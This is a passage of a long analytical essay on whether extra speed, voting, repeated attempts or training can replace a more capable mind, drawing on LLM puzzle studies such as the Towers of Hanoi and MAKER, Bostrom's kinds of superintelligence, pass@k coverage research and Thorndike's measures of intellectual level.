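| Approaches known (*Q*) | Median time per subtask | Mean time per subtask | Growth of total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | Infinite | *n*^5 |
| 5 | 4 | Infinite | *n*^2 |
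| 11 | 1.9 | 11 | *n* |
| 20 | 1.4 | 2 | *n* |
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.1 | *n* |

The mind finishes every subtask eventually, even when the mean time is infinite. With five approaches, half of the subtasks take less than 4 units, but one in a hundred takes more than 10,000, and one in 10,000 takes more than 100 million. A longer task is more likely to include one of these slow subtasks. Among *n* subtasks, the slowest typically takes about *n*^(1/α*Q*) units, because by then only about one subtask in *n* would still be unfinished. Below the critical level, a few very slow subtasks take up most of the total time, so the total grows at about the same rate as the time for the slowest subtask.

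Suppose a unit of time is one day. A mind with 20 approaches finishes 100 subtasks in about 200 days and 1,000 subtasks in about five and a half years. A mind with five approaches typically takes about 95 years for 100 subtasks and 9,500 years for 1,000. A thousand years would be plenty for the weaker mind to finish 100 subtasks, but not 1,000. The limit is practical, since the weaker mind would eventually finish, although Kwa describes minds below the threshold as getting stuck.

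The threshold would be hard to notice on short tasks. Going from 9 approaches to 11 only lowers the median time for one subtask from 2.2 units to 1.9, so a test of short questions would show smooth improvement. Well above the threshold, performance nearly plateaus, since going from 20 approaches to 100 cuts the average time by less than half.

Much depends on the assumption that a mind's approaches are independent. They probably rely on many of the same concepts and beliefs, so they may all fail together, as every approach that relied on the mistake of 1913 would have. If a shared mistake makes all of a mind's approaches useless on 1% of subtasks, its chance of finishing 1,000 subtasks is about 1 in 23,000, and extra time doesn't improve it. This would be an absolute limit, which Kwa's model leaves out.

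Another doubtful assumption is that the mind never learns a new approach. Suppose a mind with five approaches replaces them with five new ones whenever it has spent 4 units on a subtask without success. It succeeds in half of these rounds, so it needs two rounds on average and spends a mean of less than 8 units per subtask, instead of an infinite mean. The problem Kwa describes affects only a mind that can't replace its approaches, or whose new approaches are no more useful than the old ones.

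The mind also has to know which approach is fastest before trying any. If it doesn't, it can work on all of them in turn, a little at a time, which multiplies the time by *Q*. A mind with 20 approaches then averages 40 units per subtask and one with 100 averages 111, so more approaches can be a disadvantage to a mind that can't tell in advance which is fastest. The critical value is still 10.

Kwa expects such a wide range of times because most approaches to a problem either don't work or are far slower than the best. Somebody who has to invent a fast method for sorting a list may think of one good method easily, need ten times as long for another, and get nowhere with most other ideas. A crossword clue can take a second or more than an hour. These examples show that times vary a great deal, but the mean can be infinite only if there is no upper limit on them. If the mind can always fall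 back on an exhaustive search, such as Levin's, that takes a million units, the mean is finite for every *Q*. It then falls steeply, from about 2,000 units with 5 approaches to 31 with 9 and 8.5 with 11, but there is no sharp threshold.

### Language models and the Towers of Hanoi

Researchers can use language models to test what happens when a task grows longer but each step stays easy. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers made each puzzle larger in stages, generally gave each model 25 attempts at each size, and checked every move with a simulator.

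Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right on the Towers of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and they almost never solved larger puzzles. Describing the method in the prompt made no real difference. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models started writing less before answering, although they had plenty of room to write more.

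A puzzle with a short solution could also be hard for the models. In one, three actors and their three agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The solution takes 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong by about the fourth, although it could make around 100 correct moves in the Towers of Hanoi with ten disks. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few river puzzles in training. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus. It points out that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because choosing the next move in the Towers of Hanoi is trivial, whereas other puzzles require a search.

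Lawsen mainly argues that the models had the right method but didn't write out the whole solution. Some outputs included a note that the pattern continued and that the rest was left out to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves, several models wrote a correct one in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. He also noticed that the models had received zero on river puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution.

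Shojaee and colleagues later removed the larger river puzzles and the tests with more than 12 disks, but they showed that lack of space can't explain the collapse. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move at around move 40 of 255. Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens a move also supports them, since it makes 64,000 tokens enough for 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models had probably seen the program in training, and compared using it to using software in an exam on integration by hand.

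The program shows that the models had a method for the whole class, and the wrong moves show that they couldn't carry it out reliably. Neither result shows whether they could have invented the method. We should expect the same collapse from a solver that understands the puzzle perfectly but makes occasional slips. If each move is right 99% of the time, the chance of a perfect solution is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and 0.6% for nine. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, treat a sudden collapse as a sign that models match patterns instead of following an algorithm, but they also give the formula behind these figures, which produces a sudden collapse whether a model matches patterns or follows an algorithm.

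A constant rate of slips doesn't quite fit the results, though. A model that solves five disks 95% of the time gets about 99.8% of moves right. At that rate it should solve eight disks about two thirds of the time, but the models did far worse. Moves must become less reliable as the answer gets longer or the number of disks grows. Randomness in how models choose their words isn't the only cause of the slips, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when the researchers turned it off. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found a similar fall in accuracy when models had to write the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with the disks relabelled at random. The results fit a formula for small errors that build up, which the paper presents as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

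Later models can follow instructions for much longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps a model could carry out in one response. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, completed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 over 2,100. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and raising that rate to 99.9% increases the number to 693.

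Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and found that doing better on one kind didn't carry over to the others.

Newer models also still have trouble when a single step requires a long calculation. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, asked models to recover a hidden formula one term at a time. The researchers supplied the correct earlier terms, so earlier mistakes couldn't spoil the next step, but the model had to work out the effect of all those terms before finding the next one. As the number of earlier terms grew, the models became far less likely to find the next one, and smaller models collapsed sooner than frontier models. When the models could write and run programs, neither the small nor the frontier models collapsed in this way. The models could describe the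 calculation but couldn't carry it out reliably in text.

### Voting on every step

If the failures come from occasional slips, checking each step should prevent them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that does this, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't do long reasoning before it answers. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

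MAKER prompts the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but none of the earlier history. The model outputs the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats each prompt and counts the outputs as votes until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. It then includes the winning position in the next prompt.

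To see how reliable this makes a step, suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Take any series of votes in which the right answer wins by *k*. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it has *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is

*p*^(*w*+*k*) × (1 − *p*)^*w*

Now change every right vote to a wrong one and every wrong vote to a right one. The wrong answer wins this new series by *k*, and its probability is (1 − *p*)^(*w*+*k*) × *p*^*w*. The first series is more likely than the second by a factor of (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*, whatever *w* is. The same factor therefore separates the total chance of a right result from the total chance of a wrong one. Since one answer eventually wins, the two chances add up to 1, and the chance that the step is right is

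1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

For a perfect run, this has to happen 1,048,575 times in a row:

| Chance that one vote is right (*p*) | Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3 | 34% | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 99% | 4 |
| 0.6 | 46 | 99% | 230 |
| 0.5 | Any | Practically zero | About *k*² |

A model that is right 60% of the time can therefore be made as reliable as one that is right 99% of the time, using about 56 times as much computation. At 50%, the votes contain no information about which answer is right, so adding more doesn't improve accuracy. Below 50%, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting therefore also needs a minimum level of accuracy, but on each step rather than on the whole task. That level is exactly 50% only when there is one competing answer. If the wrong votes are spread over many answers, the right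 one can win with fewer than half of the votes, as long as it is the most common.

Above the minimum, longer tasks need only slightly larger leads. With *p* = 0.99, a lead of 7 would give about a 99% chance of solving 40 disks, which takes a trillion moves. Running that many steps would still be expensive, but the growing risk of a mistake would no longer be a serious obstacle.

GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error per thousand moves when it kept its replies short, so MAKER needed a lead of only 3 votes. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent. Meyerson and colleagues found that the model repeatedly made mistakes on some steps, often in replies that were very long or in the wrong format, so they had MAKER discard such replies. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

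MAKER didn't have to discover how to solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into moves, decided what the model needed to know for each one, and supplied the strategy. They did this to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight behind it, and they say it is still an open question how to find good divisions automatically. The help made little difference in this case, because language models can usually suggest the same strategy themselves. But nobody in 1907 could have listed a million small steps leading to general relativity and asked people to vote on each one.

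### Steps on which voting fails

Even when people supply the steps, a model may perform a few of them too unreliably for voting to help. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models a puzzle in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers must swap sides along a line with one empty space. A checker can only slide forward into the space or jump over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for 13 checkers of each colour, far fewer than MAKER's million. As in MAKER, the models received the strategy in advance and made one move at a time.

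In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the model o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on every step. In the checkers puzzle, it got most steps right almost every time but a few wrong more than half the time. The mistakes on these few steps were consistent, so adding more votes only made the wrong answer more certain to win.

The model usually chose a legal move but copied the new position incorrectly, so the difficulty had little to do with planning. o4-mini tended to omit one red checker from a long row, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Pushkin and Abbé think that numbering the checkers might prevent these mistakes, since the numbered disks in the Towers of Hanoi caused fewer of them. Different steps were also hard for different models, so it would make little sense to rank the steps by the intelligence they require.

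Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD, looks further ahead when the first votes disagree. The model predicts eight moves at a time, starting both from the current position and from the previous one. LEAD discards predictions that contradict moves already made, and counts the rest as votes on the next move. The success rates for o4-mini were:

| Checkers of each colour | One move at a time with voting | LEAD |
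|---|---|---|
| 11 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 76% |

Starting from a different position helped because the model's mistakes depended on where it started. In a puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got one step right only half the time when it started at that step, but every time when it started two moves earlier. So no number of votes on the isolated step could have made it reliable, but the same model could solve the step from an earlier position. For 13 checkers, LEAD used almost five times as many tokens as ordinary voting. Similarly, a reader who keeps making the mistake of 1913 won't fix it by repeating the same calculation, but might by approaching the problem from somewhere else.

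LEAD still depends on the model getting the step right from some starting point. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) describes failures that may be harder to get around. Models had to find their way through 50 mazes that they could see. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7, while none of three earlier models solved more than 4. Path length explained 11% to 21% of the variation in the earlier models' progress, but only 2% for Astra and 0.3% for Opus 5.5. Both newer models could solve mazes that took more than 75 actions, but neither solved any of the 35 mazes that contained a switch and a gate. They treated the unfamiliar object as if it followed a convention they already knew, and then stalled.

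## Whether speed, numbers or repeated attempts can replace a stronger mind

Voting can make a weak language model reliable at a step it usually gets right, but not at one it usually gets wrong. Extra speed may have a similar limit. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He called a human-like mind that only runs faster "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, but found it hard to say what.

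If the answer is no, then insight requires a minimum level of intelligence. Deutsch and Ruthenis already accept this minimum, because neither thinks a dog is a general reasoner. Vinge adds that the dog might do better if its mind were cleverly rewired first, which fits Deutsch's guess that an ape's brain could hold a human mind. The remaining dispute is whether any possible mind is as far above people as people are above dogs.

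Vinge also doubts that a person could use unlimited time well. In another version of the essay, *Technological Singularity*, he writes that a mind whose capacity never grew would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person after a few thousand years. That figure is a guess about psychology, because a machine with as much memory as a brain could run for vastly longer before it had to repeat itself.

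### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, distinguishes three ways in which a mind or system could greatly surpass people:

- A speed superintelligence does everything that a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system in many fields.
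- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

Bostrom calculates that a simulated human brain running a million times faster than a real one could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The person in the library does the same amount of thinking, but over a thousand years. If that isn't enough for the person to find general relativity, a speed superintelligence with an ordinary mind couldn't find it in a day either.

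To illustrate a collective superintelligence, Bostrom imagines a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such geniuses would be alive there at once. Because the larger population includes more exceptional minds as well as more ordinary ones, the example doesn't show that many ordinary minds can replace an exceptional one. A fairer test would use a million copies of one ordinary person.

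Bostrom compares humans with other animals to argue that the quality of a mind is different from its speed or the number of minds working together. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than ours. Ants live in large, well-organised societies, and people have trained chimpanzees and dolphins intensively, yet none of these animals reason abstractly as people do. Small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many of the abilities that set humans apart. Bostrom concludes that those abilities depend largely on how the human brain is built. He also notes that some otherwise normal people can't recognise a simple tune, and suggests that all humans may lack other talents in the same way.

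Bostrom then distinguishes what a system can do directly from what it can do by first building something better. Any of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually create the other two, so their indirect reach is the same. People also have this reach if they can eventually build a superintelligence. The three kinds may differ in their direct reach. Speed is best for long series of steps that must happen in order, and numbers are best for work that divides into separate parts. Bostrom thinks that quality is in some vague sense the most powerful, and that some problems may be beyond any number of ordinary people unless they first improve their own intelligence. He expects these problems to have many interdependent parts, so that nobody can check one step separately from the rest.

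Equal indirect reach is close to Deutsch's view that people can always build what they lack. Indirect reach also requires a minimum level of intelligence, since a dog can't design a better mind. And it doesn't show what the person in the library could do directly, because building a machine that found general relativity would be only an indirect way of reaching the theory.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's post on a chapter by Bostrom, suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, since a group has to divide the work and spend time communicating. Groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but the post notes that one fast mind could also try different approaches at different times.

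A commenter on the post doubts that adding more scientists helps science much. By the commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. They blame poor organisation, because researchers can read and act on only a small part of what their colleagues publish. Others reply that earlier scientists solved the easier problems, and one asks, "How many times do you expect general relativity to be invented?" Either explanation would produce the same decline, so the count isn't evidence for one over the other.

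### Whether quality is only a very large speed advantage

A person with a pencil can carry out any computation, including every step that a quality superintelligence takes. One could therefore object that a quality superintelligence is only much faster than a person, which would make it an extreme case of what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence rather than a separate kind.

The objection has the same gap as the argument from computational universality, because the person would need the superintelligence's program. A monkey with an unlimited computer might know it wanted bananas but couldn't write a program to get them.

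A better method can also save more time than any fixed increase in speed if the problem is large enough. Suppose one person sorts a pile of *n* cards by comparing each card with every other, which takes roughly *n*² comparisons. Another person repeatedly merges small sorted piles into larger ones, which takes roughly *n* log₂ *n*. The second person needs about 100 times fewer comparisons for 1,000 cards and about 50,000 times fewer for a million. The first person could keep up on any particular pile by working faster, but the extra speed needed keeps growing with the size of the pile.

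Speed can sometimes replace quality, as when MAKER used extra votes to make a weak model reliable. But repeated attempts don't help when each one makes the same mistake, as when a bookkeeper misreads the same smudged figure every time he adds up a column.

Comparisons between people and other apes fit both a difference of degree and a jump. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue for a difference of degree, in which people evolved a greater overall capacity to process information and to share it among memory, attention and learning. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* contrasts this with "silver bullet" theories, in which a single change, such as social reasoning or tool use, made the difference. One candidate is memory for the order of events, which Stefano Ghirlanda, Johan Lind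 and Magnus Enquist have argued is accurate in people but not in other animals. But a difference of degree can also cause a jump. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the pattern ABAB, which an animal can recognise only if it can remember at least four items. Remembering one more item lets an animal recognise a pattern that it could not recognise with a memory of three items, however long it looked.

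### How far repeated attempts can go

Nobody can speed up a dog's mind to see what happens, but researchers can run a language model as many times as they can afford. Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

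Averaged over a set of problems, this gives the model's expected coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Time at one attempt a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | About a minute |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 6,900 | 2 hours |
| 1 in a trillion | About 700 billion | 22,000 years |
| 0 | No number is enough | – |

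Coverage can distinguish between solvers that score the same with one attempt per question. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares a hypothetical model that solves each problem half the time with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% on a single attempt. With ten attempts per problem, the first model's coverage rises to 99.9%, while the second's stays at 50%.

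But no practical experiment can tell a chance of one in a trillion from no chance at all. A model with a chance of one in a trillion would fail a million attempts in a row 99.9999% of the time, and a model with no chance would always do so. A million attempts therefore can't distinguish the practical limit in the table's third row from the absolute limit in the fourth. A million failures would only rule out larger chances. If the chance were 3 in a million, for instance, a million attempts would include at least one success about 95% of the time.

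A language model normally gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so its chance of producing any given answer that fits within its maximum length is rarely exactly zero. Some settings exclude unlikely tokens, which can make the chance zero. A program that types at random also has some chance of producing any such answer, so a nonzero chance is very little evidence of a solver's capability.

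Testing a model with few attempts can also give a false picture of where coverage will stop rising. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 10% of the time and the other half once in a million attempts. Its coverage is about 50% after 100 attempts and still only 50.5% after 10,000, so an experimenter might conclude that it can't solve the rest. After a million attempts, coverage is 82%. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) show that standard ways of predicting coverage from small samples often go wrong. When each problem gets many attempts, coverage depends almost entirely on the problems with the lowest chances of success, so Kazdan and colleagues recommend using most of the available attempts on those problems.

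Their method assumes that each attempt starts from scratch, so it leaves out models that reflect on their failures or use error messages to repair a program. A person in a library would also learn from failed attempts, which means the formula may underestimate what they could do. But it may overestimate this if the person makes the same mistake every time.

### Picking the right answer

Even if one attempt is right, someone has to identify it. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that coverage assumes a checker that can do this. Programmers can run tests, and mathematicians can use proof-checking software. Most questions have no such checker, so a system that makes many attempts has to choose among them, often by taking the most common answer.

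When the final answer is chosen by vote, more attempts make the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, with the rest of its answers scattered. Ten attempts will include at least one right answer 97% of the time, but as the number of attempts grows, the chance that the right answer wins the vote falls towards zero.

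With enough attempts, voting therefore solves only the problems where the model's most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling. They measured it using 256 attempts by Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. At least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems, but voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. On about 43% of the problems, the model had produced the right answer but voting didn't choose it.

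Groups of different minds can have the same trouble if they make similar mistakes. Bay and Yearick describe a study of nine language models acting as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.39. If *n* judges have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their judgements reduces random error only as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. For the nine models this is about two. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. In the same way, a crowd of physicists who had all learned the mistaken belief of 1913 would add little to what one of them could find.

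Bostrom's point about problems whose steps nobody can check separately therefore matters, because even a million attempts at general relativity would be of little use without a good way to test them.

### Small models against large ones

In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues directly compared extra attempts with extra capability. They gave a small model extra computation to search among answers and revise them, and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that had no such help. They matched the total computation, including training, and sorted competition mathematics problems into five levels by how often the small model solved them. On the easier levels, the extra computation often helped more than using the larger model. On the hardest problems, it helped very little, and using the computation to train a larger model worked better.

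Bay and Yearick's analysis allows a similar comparison with far more attempts. They used records in which Bradley Brown and colleagues had run two Llama 3 models up to 10,000 times on each problem. One model has 8 billion parameters, or weights, and the other has 70 billion. One test, GSM8K, consists of school word problems, and the other, MATH, of competition problems:

| Test | Model | One attempt | Voting | Coverage with 10,000 attempts |
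|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 billion | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K | 70 billion | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| MATH | 8 billion | 27% | – | 98% |
| MATH | 70 billion | 48% | – | 98% |

(Bay and Yearick couldn't compute the voting scores for MATH, because their software couldn't read the answers.)

Repeated attempts let the smaller model match the larger one on both tests, but only when a perfect external checker picks out the correct answers. Without the checker, voting on thousands of the smaller model's attempts gives a lower score on GSM8K than a single attempt by the larger model.

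Matching scores on these tests also don't show that the models could solve the same harder problems. The smaller model can solve most of the problems in both sets, and with 10,000 attempts some correct numerical answers may be lucky guesses. Both models may be unable to solve the remaining 2% of MATH problems, or just very unlikely to solve them.

On a mixed set of problems, further attempts usually solve fewer and fewer new ones, because the problems that remain are the hardest. Bay and Yearick show that under a common model of difficulty, the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to *k*^(−α), where *k* is the number of attempts and α is smaller when the set has more very hard problems. If α is 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts. A model that leaves 20% unsolved after 100 attempts would leave 10% after 1,000 and 5% after 10,000. A stronger model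 that solves those problems on its first attempt can cost much less to run, even if the weaker one would eventually solve them too.

### One long attempt or many short ones

Making more attempts is different from giving one attempt more time. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two using a problem that resembles finding a route on a map. The map has two parts with no road between them, and the solver sees it only as a scrambled list of roads between numbered towns. Given a starting town and two possible destinations, the solver must say which destination it can reach.

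In the simplest version, each part of the map is a single line of towns joined by *L* roads. A solver that can look up the neighbours of one town at a time can find the answer by following the line, which takes *L* − 1 lookups. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that a solver limited to half that many lookups or slightly fewer is right exactly half the time. The town numbers are random, so the solver can't tell how the stretches of road it has seen join up. A vote among a million such solvers is therefore no more reliable than a coin toss. More attempts of the same length can't overcome this limit, but a longer attempt can.

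In another version, the route goes through a series of junctions. A short road and a long road both lead from each junction to the next, and a third road is a dead end. After the first junction, a traveller also has a fourth choice, because the unused road from the previous junction leads back. If the traveller can't tell the roads apart, the chance of picking the shortest route through *d* stages is

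1 / (3 × 4^(*d*−1))

With short roads of three sections, and long roads and dead ends of five and three, a systematic search needs to visit only about ten towns per stage:

| Stages | Chance of guessing the shortest route | Guesses for an even chance | Towns visited in one full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 2 | About 10 |
| 5 | 1 in 768 | 532 | About 50 |
| 10 | 1 in 786,432 | 545,000 | About 100 |
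| 20 | 1 in 825 billion | 570 billion | About 200 |

Mirtaheri and colleagues trained some small transformers on shortest routes and others on complete searches, using the same amount of text. On five-stage maps, the models trained on searches solved every problem, while those trained on shortest routes solved practically none. On three-stage maps, taking many samples from a model trained on shortest routes raised its success at about the rate expected from lucky guesses.

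The models trained on shortest routes didn't benefit much from being allowed to write more, because their training examples never showed what to do after a wrong turn. All of the models had the same four-layer design, so the difference came from what they had learned. This fits Deutsch's distinction between hardware and software, but it also shows that extra time does little to help a solver that has no way of using it.

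Mirtaheri and colleagues found a similar pattern in three larger models with 32 billion parameters. The models did no better than chance until they wrote roughly 1,000 tokens. Voting among shorter attempts was almost useless, but it helped once the attempts were long enough.

The exponential gap applies to a problem designed to have one. The proof covers solvers that look up one town at a time, and Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge they haven't proved that transformers have this limit. Still, the result weakens any conclusion about a model's minimum level that rests only on many short attempts. It is also a reason to distinguish Bostrom's speed superintelligence from his collective superintelligence. On a problem like this, one person with a thousand years could succeed, while a million people with a few hours each would fail if they couldn't share their notes.

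### Whether training adds abilities or only makes success likelier

Further training can also change a model's chances of solving a problem. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this lets a model solve new problems or only makes it better at problems it could already solve occasionally.

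In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the base models they were made from. The trained models did better with a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied mostly made existing lines of reasoning more likely, and could even reduce the range of problems a model was able to solve.

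Dragoi and colleagues reply that lucky guesses can produce the same pattern. In one set of probability problems, the answers had only 30 possible values. Picking one at random would give the right answer at least once in 100 attempts 97% of the time. Before reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 solved every problem in this set at least once when given 8,192 attempts at each, but this is weak evidence that it could do the mathematics.

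They propose counting only the problems that a model gets right in at least a certain share of its attempts. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training examples, the results before and after the most successful training method were:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 8% | 28% |
| Problems solved in at least 20% of attempts | 15% | 34% |
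| Problems solved in at least 80% of attempts | 1% | 23% |

This is a large gain in reliability, but it doesn't settle whether the base model could ever have solved the problems that the new model solves reliably. The measure also leaves out rare successes that aren't lucky guesses. For example, if a model writes a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts and a proof checker accepts it, the model has solved the problem.

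Dragoi and colleagues mention another reply, by Wen and colleagues, who count an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Other follow-up studies found that training widened the range of solvable problems in some domains and narrowed it in others. So the original finding doesn't hold for all reinforcement learning.

The map problem shows how a model can change when it is trained only on its own successes. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a small model that had learned to write a direct route, though not always the shortest one. It occasionally took a wrong turn, went back and still reached the destination, which none of its training examples had shown. They had it attempt 500,000 problems, trained it on the attempts that a checker accepted, and repeated this several times. On three-stage maps, the share of its attempts that contained a valid route rose from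 21% to 92% after four rounds, and its successful attempts became longer. The model came to rely on searching, which it had previously done only occasionally and by accident. In one sense, though, the training only made existing behaviour more likely, because every new example came from the model itself.

Making success more likely can also be enough to remove a practical limit. If a base model gets each of 40 independent steps right half the time, its chance of solving the whole problem is about one in a trillion. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, that chance rises to about 13%.

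### Newer models on FrontierMath

Newer AI models have solved problems in FrontierMath that earlier ones had not. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. It also solved the only problem in the set that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

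If the 2025 models had needed only a little more luck to solve these problems, a few repeated attempts would have raised their scores a great deal. But a score of 5% doesn't show how many of the problems they would have solved at least once in 10,000 attempts, or whether they would have succeeded with much more time per attempt. The newer model may have reasoned for longer on each problem, in which case part of the improvement came from the extra time. It may also have seen more mathematics in training or made better use of software. The two scores also aren't strictly comparable, because the problems changed between them.

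Other recent successes also combine a stronger model with a lot of computation. Claude's discovery of the new 3-SAT method, for example, used both, so it doesn't show whether an older model could have found the method by generating as much text.

Researchers could separate the effects of capability and time by giving a 2025 model the same software as a 2026 model, at least as many tokens per attempt, and thousands of attempts, with a checker to test the answers. If the older model caught up, its earlier failures would have come from practical limits. If it still failed on some problems, those would be good candidates for problems that need a minimum level above the older model's. But the failures would show only that its chance of success was below a few in ten thousand per attempt, not that it was zero.

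## Whether more time lets people solve harder test problems

Psychologists have run a rough version of this experiment on people by giving the same intelligence test with and without a time limit. If people differed only in speed, removing the limit would make their scores converge. Suppose one person needs 30 seconds for each problem on an 18-problem test and another needs a minute. After nine minutes, the first person has solved all 18 and the second has solved nine, but after 18 minutes both have solved them all.

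### Level, range and speed

In *The Measurement of Intelligence*, the psychologist Edward Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues (1927) separate speed from other differences in ability, describing a person's intellect by three measurements. Level is how hard a task the person can do, range is how many tasks of equal difficulty the person can do, and speed is how quickly the person does them.

They considered level the most important because it is "irreplaceable by anything save itself". Suppose an employer needs 144 tasks done at some level, and the best available person can do only 72. The employer can hire someone who can do 45 of the rest and someone else who can do the last 27. If the best person does ten tasks a minute and the employer needs 20, five ordinary people who each do two a minute will make up the difference. But if a task is too hard for everyone available, hiring more of the same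 people won't get it done. This argument assumes that each person works on whole tasks, so it leaves out groups that divide a hard task into easy steps, as MAKER did with the tower puzzle.

To measure level, Thorndike and colleagues needed a definition of difficulty that didn't depend on speed, so they called one task harder than another if fewer people could do it when they had so much time that more would not help. They accepted that testers could only approximate this. For example, they would not give a child ten hours to fill in one incomplete sentence, although one child in ten thousand might fail for nine hours and succeed in the tenth. They thought the experiment would be valuable, but that the child's time could be better used.

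They also warned against allowing so much time that growth or training changed the person's intellect. That rules out the person in the library, who would be training for a thousand years. A test of that person's level on arrival would not measure what they could do after a century of study.

A single task is a poor test of level, because success may depend on whether somebody happens to know one word. Thorndike and colleagues therefore used sets of 40 short tasks of similar difficulty: ten sentences to complete, ten arithmetic problems, ten questions about word meanings, and ten instructions or passages to understand. A person passed a set by getting at least 20 right.

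Counting several tasks together sharpens the boundary between passing and failing. In one of the easiest sets of ten words, about 93% of 250 eighth-grade pupils knew a typical word, and 98% knew at least five of the ten. In the hardest set, 11% knew a typical word and fewer than 1% knew at least five. A person's level in this system is roughly the difficulty at which they get half of the tasks right, much like ability in item response theory, so they may still get some harder tasks right.

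### Raven's matrices with and without a time limit

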